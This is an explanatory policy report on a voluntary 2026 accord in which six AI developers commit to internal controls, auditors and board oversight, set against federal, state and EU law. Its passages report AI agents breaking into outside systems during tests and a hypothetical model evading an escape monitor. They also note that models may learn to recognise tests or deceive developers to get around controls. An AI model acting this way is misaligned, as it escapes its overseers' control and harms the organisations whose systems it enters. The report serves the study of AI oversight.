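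The phrase "operating as intended" limits the third layer more than any of these gaps do, because the company decides what it intends. For example, a company might build a monitor that it expects to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems. An auditor who finds that it catches half can report that it is operating as intended, and has no duty to ask whether half is good enough.

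The last layer is an "independent committee of the board of directors". It oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditors find. The board appoints the committee from its own members, whom the company pays. The signatories did not adopt stock exchanges' rules, or any others, on when a director counts as independent.

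A committee's power will depend on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who defy him. OpenAI says its board's safety committee already has the authority to delay a release, but the signatories did not give every committee that authority.

All the reports go no further than the board committee, and nobody has promised to show any of them to customers or the public. Yet according to the Accord, the four layers will give customers, the public and each company confidence that the technology works as intended.

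### Standards, later law and moral force

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Good common standards would fill many of the gaps above. They could, for example, define a robust control or specify what an auditor must be allowed to see. But the signatories set no deadline for writing the standards and did not say how they would settle disagreements or whether they would publish them.

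Antitrust law may also limit what the companies can agree on, because competitors that jointly hold back their products can look like a cartel even when their motive is safety. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A cautious lawyer would therefore steer the group towards standards for testing models and away from standards for when to release them, although release standards would do more to prevent an accident. In the securities industry, courts have often shielded rules from antitrust claims when the SEC supervises them, but the six companies have no such protection.

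The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is a concession from an administration that usually describes new AI rules as a threat to growth, although it does not oblige any company to support a bill or Trump to sign one. Members of Congress can quote it, and may soon want to, since Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the Accord's principles. The companies also wrote that the controls were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone" whether or not the law required them, so they will find it awkward to argue that a law requiring the same controls would be an unreasonable burden.

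Until such a law exists, the Accord is, in Trump's words, "morally binding". He also called it "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times, but courts enforce a constitution, and none will order a company to form a board committee because its chief executive signed the Accord. A second law firm's review, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), links "morally binding" to the "absence of any formal enforcement mechanism".

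A moral obligation can still influence a company, because breaking it could damage the company's reputation or anger the president. The federal government buys AI, licenses exports of chips and investigates companies, so few executives would want Trump to accuse them publicly of breaking their word. But this pressure depends on Trump's attention. He could apply it for reasons unrelated to safety, or ignore a breach by a company he likes. Since the reports stay inside the companies, he might never hear of a breach unless an accident or a leak revealed it.

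### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which has four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), their tasks include reviewing how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommending how the government could respond better, including by using powers it already has.

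The choice of leaders suggests more interest in enforcing existing law than in writing new law. Baker Botts reports that Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies but has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he has supervised a self-regulatory organisation.

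The Force's charter directs it to deal with AI threats without overregulating, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton compared the task to the early days of flight, when the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison supports stricter rules than he has proposed, because the federal government, not the airline, must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry paying passengers.

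The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, ending about 12 February 2027. The president's science advisers will contribute a study of three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the Accord. Michael is building a system through which AI laboratories would give the government early warning of hacks and other failures.

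That system would fill the Accord's most obvious gap by getting information out of the companies. The Force's leaders announced that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". In their first case, AI agents that Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton cited the incident as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and that officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Clayton rejected the idea that a company might escape blame because its agent had acted on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites.

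Clayton's position is stricter than the Accord, which does not require its signatories to report anything to the government. But an official's statement on television does not make reporting mandatory. Unless it becomes mandatory, a company that stays silent risks angering the Force and facing whatever penalties existing law provides. Legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* warn that product liability and hacking laws will be difficult to apply because legislators did not write them with AI models in mind.

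Kupor has gone furthest in describing how the government might check the companies. He told CNBC that officials would not "sit around and wait" until the companies reported that the job was done. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to corporate boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. This would be co-regulation if officials also approved the standards the auditors applied. However, the Force had announced no such scheme by early December.

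Before the Accord, officials elsewhere in the administration had proposed a self-regulatory organisation for companies producing the most advanced models. They circulated a draft executive order to create one, according to two people who had seen it, but the order stalled, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports. The Accord does not replace that proposal. FINRA's members must belong to do business and can lose their livelihoods if they break its rules, whereas a company can leave the Accord by announcing that it is leaving. Trump also said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not explain what it would do.

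### The dates set in December

The Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and gave them deadlines. The White House described these in three ways, which differed in how strongly they were worded.

| Layer | Next step | Date | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
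| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Board committee | Meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | Will aim to |

The weakest wording applies to the board committee, which receives all the reports. According to CNA, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee met in March would not have broken a commitment. The caution may be innocent, since a board may need to recruit new directors before it can form an independent committee, which would take longer than hiring an auditor.

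The technical controls have no completion date. The fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, shows that the companies agreed only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for controls that monitor alignment in critical areas and keep models out of systems they should not enter. A company could meet this commitment by publishing a timeline on 31 December that ends in 2028. In September the same companies had promised to implement the controls, so the December text makes the plan more definite without bringing the controls any closer.

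The companies will hire their auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards are due. Until then, an auditor may have only a company's own intentions to measure it against. The White House called the standards "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. If they each write their own, the Accord would be a collection of company policies.

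Even so, the dates make the Accord easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to see whether each company has published a roadmap, and journalists can ask each one to name its auditor. The dates also give the Force a reason to call the companies back, which the Accord itself did not.

### A failed control, one week before release

Suppose one of the six companies plans to release a new model with a monitor that raises an alarm when the model tries to reach outside computers without permission. The company designed the monitor to catch 95% of attempts. A week before the release, the external auditor stages 200 attempts, and the monitor catches 120 of them, or 60%.

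The external auditor must assess whether the control works as intended. The control does not, and the auditor reports this finding to the board committee. But the signatories set no deadline for these reports, and if the committee meets every three months, its next meeting may fall long after the release.

The engineers who run the monitor have promised "robust" controls, so they should repair it, and the internal team must ensure that they do. The only guide to timing is in the Accord's opening lines, which call for companies to resolve problems "promptly". The Accord does not make the release depend on the repair. The company could postpone the launch until the monitor works, or it could launch on schedule, repair the monitor the following month, and argue that a month was prompt. It could also decide that 60% was acceptable and change the target, in which case the monitor would be operating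 as intended without any repair.

The chief executive and the board can stop the release because they run the company. The Accord adds nothing to that authority. The internal team can stop the release only if the company has chosen to give it that power. The auditor cannot stop it, and could resign in protest but would probably be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Under the Accord, the company does not have to tell anyone outside about the failed test, including the Force, the other five signatories and the customers who are about to buy the model. State laws, or the voluntary government reviews of new models that Trump ordered in June, might still bring officials in. Clayton's demand for prompt notification would not obviously apply, because he was talking about agents that had already entered someone's systems, and the model in this example has not. If it later broke into a hospital's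 computers through the gap in the monitor, the company would be expected to report the break-in, and officials might then learn about the test.

Financial auditors work under a stricter rule. If the auditor of a listed American company finds a serious illegal act and the board fails to deal with it after a formal warning, the company has one business day to notify the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must notify the SEC instead. A similar clause in the Accord would have brought the failed monitor to a public official's attention before the release, without requiring a government agency to approve every model.

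### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to internal controls and several layers of review. This reasoning has some merit, since a company that spends heavily on safety can fall behind rivals that do not, and that risk is smaller if they all adopt the same structure. However, "every major American lab" is accurate only if Microsoft and Amazon are not counted.

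In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also found the Accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Less than two weeks before the signing, Gadinis (2026) had argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already had internal safety systems and needed independent standard-setting and auditing, rather than a regulator under White House control. The Accord meets one of these two needs, since it provides for outside auditors but leaves the companies to write the standards themselves.

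Critics mostly object to the lack of public authority. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published before the Accord, draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. If that is true of organisations with FINRA's powers, it applies with more force to the Accord, which has none of those powers. Wheeler (2026) likewise saw a need to ensure that AI laboratories make decisions in the public interest, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

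Senator Elizabeth Warren tied the objection to Huang's personal conduct. In December a Senate committee questioned him about an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which the Associated Press reported could have let more powerful chips reach Beijing. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws. One executive's relationship is weak evidence about how six companies will test their models, but the accord depends on the good faith of the people who signed it, so doubts about any one of them can undermine it.

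Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". An auditor can confirm that a monitor sounded its alarm 190 times out of 200 without being able to tell whether the model had learned to recognise the test. Legal force would not solve that problem, but it could give auditors the access they need to work on it. Purser's institute and the six companies agree that outsiders should examine frontier models, but disagree about whether a company should be free to refuse.

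## The laws and agencies that still bind the companies

American developers regulate themselves only in part. Three states and the European Union impose safety duties on them, while federal agencies rely mostly on general laws against deception, hacking and negligence, which apply once something has gone wrong. A company that signed the Accord can refuse an auditor without breaking any law, but from 1 January 2028 an Illinois law will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year.

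### Federal review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order on government review of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as a power company that wants to fix weaknesses in its own systems.

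All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under its review scheme. If NSA testers found that a model could shut down a city's water supply, the order would give them no power to delay its release. A draft that the White House rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

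The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the order more significant than its voluntary form suggests, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a review period managed by the government. Congress could later make the reviews compulsory without first having to create a system for them. Officials had 60 days to design the framework for the reviews, but the White House had not published it by early September.

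The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers, but it cannot force a company to hand over a model. It tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, whereas the June order covers only hacking ability. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, noted that the Center has much of the government's technical expertise and that reviews under the order may build on its work.

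Export controls are the federal government's one compulsory power over the models themselves, and it has used them against two of Anthropic's models. But Congress wrote export law to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, so the law is poorly suited to controlling a model that also endangers Americans.

### Investigators, prosecutors and lawsuits

The FTC can compel companies to produce evidence. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October 2026. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Curi's source said that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify. The agency confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which wrongly suggests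 that the executives would testify before Congress. The FTC questions witnesses itself, and it can ask a federal court to enforce a demand if a company refuses to cooperate.

The FTC's authority covers "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which can give a voluntary promise some legal force. Suppose a signatory of the Accord told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them. The Accord would not make that illegal, but the FTC could treat the statement as deception. The FTC would have a harder case against a company that made no claims and whose AI agent damaged a stranger's website during a test.

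For a first offence of this kind, the FTC can usually only order the company to change its conduct, but it can impose fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

How forcefully the FTC acts will depend on very few people. Only two of its five seats were filled on 1 December, both by Republicans, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Commerce Committee Questions Federal Trade Commission Nominee* (2026). If they dropped the investigation, there would be no Democratic commissioner to object. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April that the agency should not be an overarching regulator of AI.

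State officials can bring similar cases without waiting for the federal government. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. They allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

The Justice Department can prosecute, but it has aimed its new AI task force mainly at those who misuse the technology. Attorney General Todd Blanche created the task force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal organisations and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud". A developer that loses control of an agent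 during a test is not in any of these groups, unless it lies about what happened.

The task force could still influence developers' behaviour. It will write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. American prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it had a serious system for preventing offences, so the guidance could give developers a reason to maintain the controls they promised in the Accord. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of the task force's leaders also said the department would press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

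Federal hacking law is poorly suited to accidents. In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. But the main hacking statute generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in. Their case would be somewhat stronger if the company had repeated the test after learning that its agents had escaped.

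Victims can sue for compensation. The Super Intelligence Force has been considering how the government might use existing liability law against AI companies, according to Baker Botts. In a negligence case, the owner of a damaged website would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Courts in many states won't award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial. Product liability can be easier to prove because a victim may need to show only that a product was defective, but courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in a case over a teenager's suicide.

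A company that loses one of these lawsuits must obey the judgment. The damages have no fixed upper limit, so they may deter a developer more than a small fine would. But a court usually acts after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe might not have enough money to pay for it.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

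*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and govern their own use of their models, according to Latham & Watkins. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so the law covers work that the public never sees. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models.

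As under the Accord, each company writes most of its own rules, but in California a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its published framework. In the earlier example, a company's monitor caught 60% of a model's escape attempts instead of the intended 95%. If the company's framework promised not to release a model until the monitor caught 95% of attempts, releasing it anyway would be illegal, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

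The attorney general would first have to learn of the failure. The law helps by protecting employees who report serious dangers and letting them sue an employer that retaliates, as Steptoe notes. The company could also rewrite its framework to promise less, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to events that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that enters a government website but injures nobody. It could still have to report the incident if the model deceived it to get around controls and thereby increased a catastrophic risk.

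New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. They require incident reports within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Illinois allows only 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois reports must also state whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This matters because many of the summer's break-ins began in companies' own tests. Both states can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also adopted California's whistleblower protection, which New York left out, according to DLA Piper (2026).

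The annual audit is the main innovation in Illinois. It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The company must send a redacted copy of the auditor's report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, whereas the Accord lets it keep such reports private. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements, so a developer with an unambitious framework could still pass. The requirement to have a framework also does not take effect in Illinois until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

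Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. That standard mainly requires transparency, and no developer needs a state's permission to train or release a model. The maximum fine of $3 million would be 0.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, and a far smaller share for Google. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the law in New York and Illinois, so residents cannot sue if that official doesn't act.

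### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, a power called *preemption*, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a unit to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The unit planned to argue, among other things, that states were unconstitutionally regulating commerce beyond their borders, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. ExecutiveGov reports that the Justice Department's new task force has absorbed the unit and its open cases.

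In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws. The proposal mainly concerns companies that distort a system's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, so it threatens state laws on AI discrimination more than laws on catastrophic risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

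A state may weaken its AI law without losing in court, as Colorado did. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the state's 2024 law, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced it with one based mostly on giving people notice. Using lawsuits to pressure California, New York and Illinois together would be harder.

Unlike these measures, a federal statute could preempt state laws. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. An earlier House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith,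 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The industry's best argument against state AI laws is that complying with many different rules is costly, and small companies are least able to afford it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that figure covers AI laws of every kind. The argument is much weaker against the three frontier laws, which closely resemble each other and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

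Yet the states may be more willing to give up authority over frontier safety than over other parts of AI policy. On 22 November the National Governors Association agreed that the federal government should oversee national and international risks while states keep their authority over areas they already govern, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state borders to the federal government. Many state leaders might accept one federal law on frontier models if it were at least as strict as their own.

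### What the election has changed so far

The election of 3 November 2026 had not changed any AI law by early December. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the new Congress does not meet until 3 January 2027.

The result has already affected the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed that the bill override only state laws weaker than itself. She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting. It would extend federal rules to work inside the laboratories by requiring disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

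Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need substantial Republican support.

Investigations are easier to start, because Trump cannot veto a congressional subpoena. From January, Democratic committee chairs could subpoena the auditors' reports written under the Accord. That could reveal hidden problems, but it would not force companies to fix them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Congress will issue.

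### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets the largest fines written specifically for frontier developers. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Since 2 August 2025 developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models already on the market by that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

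Stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by simulating attacks.

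The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model for its own tests. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

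A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Nvidia was not on the Commission's first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, but the law still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies. Under the safety chapter, companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that a model was involved.

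The US government has pressed the EU to relax its digital rules. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object to the draft code. That August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. The threat wasn't limited to the AI Act, but a Commission official weighing a fine against an American developer has to consider how the US might retaliate.

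### How a foreign law reaches American users

European rules can change what a company does everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". It happens when a company wants access to the European market and finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than two. Frontier models fit this description well because they are so expensive to train. If a developer finds in tests for the EU that its model will help someone make a nerve agent, and retrains it to refuse, American users normally get the safer model too.

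The effect is weaker for anything a company can change by country. A company can switch on a filter only for European users, or answer the Commission's questions without telling American officials. It can also hold back a European launch, as Meta did with some new models in 2024 over unclear rules. The Commission can remove a model from the European market while Americans continue to use it.

The AI Act is most limited in its coverage of models that a company keeps for itself, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Developers must manage systemic risks throughout the life of a model they intend to sell in Europe, including during training, but a model used only inside an American laboratory may never come under the Act. California's law applies to that laboratory more directly, but its fines are much smaller.

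| Rule | Who enforces it | Training and internal use, or only release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Nobody; participation is voluntary | Review before release | None |
| FTC Act | FTC | Any stage, if the conduct is unfair or deceptive | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| Federal hacking law | Justice Department | Any stage, but usually requires intent | Fines and prison |
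| Liability law | Injured parties, through the courts | Any stage, usually after harm | Damages |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Both | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | State attorney general | Both | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois safety act (from 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | State attorney general | Both | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
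| EU AI Act | European Commission | Release in the EU, and training of models meant for it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

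## Whether voluntary commitments are kept

Researchers have checked some of the safety promises that AI companies have made to governments since July 2023. Their evidence suggests that companies tend to keep promises that require little of them and loosen those that could hold back a product while rivals move ahead. However, two leading laboratories held back some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

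### The promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that made promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording. For instance, the promise to protect unreleased model weights became three questions: whether a company stores the weights securely, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme for catching insiders who might leak them. A company earned a point when its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

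Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises, such as a general commitment to "protecting children".

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The five companies that later signed the Accord averaged about 71%, although Nvidia scored only 50%. The sixth signatory, Elon Musk's xAI, made no promises in 2023 and has no score.

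Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies that make no such content passed automatically, but the eight that do make it averaged 83.9%, higher than the average for any other promise. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, apparently because it gives Palantir no credit in the first and full marks in the second. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

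Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies had published, and only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, scores zero. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its promises without publishing proof. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

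The study also cannot show that the promises changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that followed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To find out, they recommended that companies report publicly on what they have done to meet each promise, which the Accord does not require.

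### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because one of them had a deadline. In the text AGORA reproduces, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the February 2025 summit in France. They could change their approach later if they told the public and gave their reasons. Sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit, and four more joined afterwards.

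Many companies missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, though publishing a document is about the easiest thing a company can promise. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, eleven of the twenty companies had published a framework by early 2025. IBM and Samsung had published something less, and seven, including Nvidia and Mistral, had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not kept the promise by November 2025, eighteen months after making it. One of the Chinese signatories, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

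The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the first sixteen companies more strictly, asking whether each had fulfilled every part of the promise. It found that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published frameworks. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

The frameworks also commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared twelve of them with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossibly high standard does not fully explain the low scores. The scores measure what companies promised, and a company can behave better or worse than its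 framework.

Vague wording also makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the most serious steps, including a pause in development. If a company says it may consider a pause and then carries on, nobody can show that it broke its word. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) makes the same point and notes that two companies, Anthropic and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had promised to pay for outside reviews of their compliance.

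### How the promises change

Companies also revise their frameworks, and most changes to existing commitments loosen them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to just under half.

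When companies published their own account of a revision, they did not specifically identify 64% of the changes, including 30% that they did not mention even in general terms. They left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. In one case, Google DeepMind replaced the numerical example in its threshold for models that speed up AI research, a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace, with a substantial increase over "historical rates". In its announcement, the company described its capability levels as "sharpened".

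xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. That appears to break the Seoul promise to explain changes, which is a clearer failure than a weak threshold.

These percentages are less certain than they look because Zhu worked alone, used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and had no second person check it independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, the results often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but most changes were still coded as weakenings. The study also covers only documents, so it does not show whether companies honoured the promises they kept in writing or abandoned the ones they deleted.

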